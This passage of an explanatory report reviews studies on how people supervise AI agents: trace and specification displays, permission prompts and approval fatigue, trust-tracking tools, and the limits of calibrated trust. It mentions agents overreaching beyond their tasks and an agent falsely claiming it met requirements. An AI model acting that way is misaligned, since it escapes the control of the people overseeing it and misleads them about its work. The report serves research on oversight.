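The second study compared three shorter displays of finished runs:

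- A **flowchart** showed the main steps in order.
- A **citation** display gave the answer in prose, with links to screenshots.
- A **specification** listed what the answer had to satisfy and which assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 390 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
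| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

The flowchart did worst at exposing errors. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the steps looked reasonable. The steps did look reasonable, because the agent had usually made its mistake in carrying out one of them. But each display was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the result.

### More confidence, and the same errors

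For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the display around the specification. The new version marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions, and linked every item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this version and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced tasks and displays across participants.

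The counts in this table follow from the paper's percentages and average ratings:

| | Ordinary display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence, all judgements (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
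| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |

With each display, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers. Accuracy rose only because they rejected two fewer right answers with the redesigned display.

People's confidence changed more with the redesigned display. With the ordinary display, they were clearly less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and a supervisor could have used that doubt to decide which answers to check again. With the redesigned display, that difference in confidence disappeared.

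Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues express these changes as Hedges' *g*, which gives a difference in units of standard deviation. It was 0.18 for accuracy, 0.56 for confidence overall and 0.85 for confidence in missed errors. All three estimates are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants, and only the interval for confidence in missed errors (0.01 to 1.88) excludes zero. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays.

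The redesign did save about 40 seconds for each error caught. That is useful to a clerk who reviews dozens of runs a day, provided the extra confidence doesn't lead the clerk to stop checking.

### Asking before the agent acts

Reviewing a run after it finishes is too late to stop a payment. The alternative is to require permission before the agent acts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compares three ways to do this. Users either approved actions as they came up, left the decision to an automatic system that referred some actions to them, or wrote their own rules in advance.

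In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an initial sample of 94 participants blocked the least overreach (actions that exceed the agent's proper task) when they wrote their own rules. They blocked 25 percentage points less than with step-by-step approval and 19 points less than with the automatic system.

Step-by-step approval also let many overreaching actions through. When a prompt showed participants such an action, they approved it in 96 of 238 cases (40%). The rate was 46% with the automatic system and 67% for people with their own rules, but the 67% isn't a fair comparison because those people saw only the actions that their rules had referred to them. Prompts still stopped a good share of the overreach, while the agent completed most of the actions that its tasks required.

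In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic takes this as a sign that review can become a habit, a problem it calls approval fatigue. But it also acknowledges that most requests are probably safe, and the approval rate alone can't distinguish careful users from careless ones. If 30 of 1,000 requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the bad requests.

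Anthropic has since made an automatic mode the default on several plans, and reports that the mode matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and published the results to explain the change.

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask users less often about harmless actions while still requiring their approval for serious ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly treats logging and a later check as sufficient for low-risk navigation, but generally recommends a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions.

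The timing of a check matters too. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of a 20-step task. If the user checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo 18 steps, compared with three if the user checks every five steps. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. However, faster completion doesn't mean people caught more errors.

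### How supervision changes with experience

People supervise an agent differently once they know it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code, where users could approve each action or let the agent run without asking. Blockchain News, a news site, gives the study's main figures:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
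| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

One reading is that experienced users have learned to supervise better by intervening when something looks wrong instead of approving every step. A person watching for trouble may notice more than one clicking through prompts.

But the figures fit other explanations. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Users who stop approving each action may interrupt more because they have fewer chances to refuse. Anthropic also points out that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may come from users setting the product up as they always wanted it. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to continue. If cautious people gave up early, the average would shift even if nobody changed their habits.

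Software practitioners also tend to supervise agents less closely as their confidence grows, according to interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). In the paper's survey, 30.8% of respondents reviewed changes step by step. Several interviewees skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because it was too long or took too much attention.

Supervising an agent less is good calibration if the agent has proved reliable on that kind of work. Neither source can show whether the reduced supervision was justified, because both record how people supervised but not which of the accepted actions were wrong.

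### Tracking trust during use

In principle, software could watch for misplaced trust and correct it on the spot. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, built a chatbot that tries this. It keeps two scores between 0 and 1. The human score, *H*, depends mostly on whether the user accepts each answer and partly on the user's ratings. The machine score, *M*, depends on what an observer records about the quality of the answers. The chatbot then calculates

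gap = *H* − *M*

A gap above a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, counts as over-trust, and an equally large negative gap as under-trust.

Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks over 144 recorded steps. The observers secretly planted flaws in some answers. In one legal session, a flaw lowered *M* to 0.49 while *H* stayed at 0.88. The participant noticed, and at the next step *H* fell to 0.65.

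That response was unusual, since the human score didn't change after 16 of 25 such drops in quality. On its own, the standard warning, a request to verify the output carefully, left the human score unchanged on 21 of 26 steps with over-trust.

Correcting the faulty answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust. But a correction raises *M* by design, so it narrows the gap even if the user's attitude stays the same. *H* also rose in three of the six cases.

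The machine score is the weak point because it starts at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test, which has little to do with reading a contract. Users therefore appear to under-trust the chatbot at the start of every session, and the chatbot tells them they can rely on it before it has done any work. Ding and colleagues themselves conclude that calibration should start from evidence about the task.

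The company in the invoice example could collect such evidence from its own log. Each approval record would need the clerk's decision, the time taken and the version of the screen. The company would later add whether the invoice was right. It would need to check a random sample of approved invoices, because clerks' mistakes would otherwise stay hidden. With these records it could fill in the table of accepted errors and delayed payments for each kind of invoice. It could also tell clerks which of their approvals were mistakes.

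### What to put on the screen

The log of the invoice run could supply at least five different displays:

| Display | What the clerk would see | Main weakness | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | All 14 spans | Too long to read for every invoice | Tested: people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers |
| Summary of steps | "Updated supplier, checked amount, paid" | A sensible list of steps can hide a bad one | Tested as a flowchart: people caught 9 of 23 wrong answers |
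| Evidence per requirement | "New account number confirmed by phone: no record" | Misleads if it repeats the agent's own claims | Tested twice: promising at first, then no better than the full trace at exposing errors |
| Past success on similar tasks | "60 of the last 100 invoices from new suppliers were right" | Can't show which invoice is wrong | Not tested with agents in the studies described here |
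| Preview of an irreversible action | "About to pay 4,800 euros to a new account ending in 7754" | Loses force if it appears too often | Permission prompts tested: people refused about 60% of overreach |

An agent's past success rate would be the most direct help to users in calibrating their trust, provided it covers tasks similar to the current one. If the agent had made only 10 errors in 4,900 other invoices, its overall success rate would be 99%, and a clerk who saw that number beside an invoice from a new supplier would trust the agent far too much. This screen should show the risk estimates for particular kinds of action and the number of runs each estimate is based on.

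People may still give such figures little weight. Ventura and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which the accuracy people observed often influenced them more than the accuracy they were told. A figure may therefore work better if clerks also hear how their own recent approvals turned out.

Evidence for each requirement could be independent of the agent's account. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) let a web agent practise a task several times, then derived checks from its successes and failures. For example, after the agent sets the number of adult passengers, a check might confirm that the page shows the right number. Users then verify a few key page states instead of watching a long recording. This saves time, since in an earlier part of the study six people each needed about 15 minutes to find the faults in three recordings, even though they knew the agent had failed.

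With the checks and recovery steps, the agent's success rate rose from 24.2% to 70.1% across 15 tasks. Nine users found it easier to monitor and became more willing to trust it. Some of that extra trust was presumably deserved, since the agent had improved. But it still failed about three times in ten, and a general increase in trust doesn't show that people stopped relying on it in those cases.

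Of the 20 students in Pochampally and colleagues' study, 15 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. None of them used a version of the agent with a preview, so the study can't show whether a preview would have helped them catch a bad email.

A reasonable screen for the accounts agent would show a preview of each first payment to a new account, any missing evidence (such as "no call to the supplier on record") and the agent's success rate on that kind of invoice, with the full trace one click away. There are plausible reasons for including each part, but the combination still needs to be tested.

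### Whether the log or the display is at fault

These results support the objection to basing trust on logs that visible detail can reassure people without helping them judge the agent's work. A clerk who sees 14 tidy spans knows that someone recorded the work carefully, and may then assume that the agent did the work carefully. Participants in the second display study justified wrong judgements in this way, by pointing to the evidence on the screen.

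The fault may lie in the display rather than the log. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the redesigned display's annotations by hand, following the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the screen showed a green tick, which made the claim look verified. A display that gave ticks only for observed facts, such as a value read back from the database, would avoid this problem, but the study does not show whether people would judge better with it.

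In both versions of the third study, participants had the complete trace and still accepted nearly half the wrong answers. A log may contain everything a user needs without improving the user's judgement. It can still be valuable to an investigator who has a day to spend on one run, but that is a different benefit from helping a clerk who has two minutes.

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to keep the facts constant and change only their arrangement. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) does this in a study where 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions to approve or deny an agent's action, with one of four displays. Two of the displays contain identical facts, but one lists the agent's earlier actions by time and the other links them to the consequence of the action awaiting approval. At step 6 of the invoice run, the linked display would put the new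 account number, its source in an email and the pending payment side by side, so the clerk wouldn't have to remember step 4. If people decide better with the linked display, the difference must come from the arrangement, because the facts are the same.

### When calibrated trust is the wrong aim

Benk and Sokol object to calibration as a general goal. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in a foggy trail with a storm coming. A program correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter there, slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The recommendation was accurate and the hiker's trust in it was warranted, but that doesn't show the decision was good. Perhaps the hiker should have waited or turned back, which the program never suggested as options.

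They distinguish *small-world* problems, in which people can list the options and possible outcomes, from *large-world* problems, in which the goals or options are themselves unclear. Calibration needs a known right answer to compare trust with, so it suits only small-world problems. In large-world problems, asking whether to trust the recommendation can distract people from asking whether they have framed the problem well. Using the system may even change what they want, and therefore the standard they judge it by.

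Benk and Sokol consider the objection that calibration only needs better mathematics, with explicit costs and probabilities like those in the invoice case. They answer that this works only once someone has settled what the problem is, which is usually the hard part. They also admit that their own view has a difficulty, since few people would call the hiker's choice a success, however sound the reasoning behind it.

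Paying an invoice is close to a small-world problem. The account either belongs to the supplier or it doesn't, and the company can count errors and delays, so calibration is a sensible aim. The company couldn't count errors this way if it asked the agent to recommend a supplier for the next five years, because the answer depends on how the company weighs price against reliability and on events nobody can foresee.

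This can happen even with simple tasks. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant considered a list with only five of six tuna recipes good enough. The aquarium's price varied by day, and among the participants who noticed, one preferred the average and another the maximum. Only two participants noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

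For tasks like these, a list of the agent's assumptions may help users more than a measure of how much to trust it. Some participants in the third study asked to edit the assumptions and have the agent continue from there. To support this, the log would have to record each choice the agent made on the user's behalf, the alternatives, and any correction, so that the next run could start from what the user wanted.
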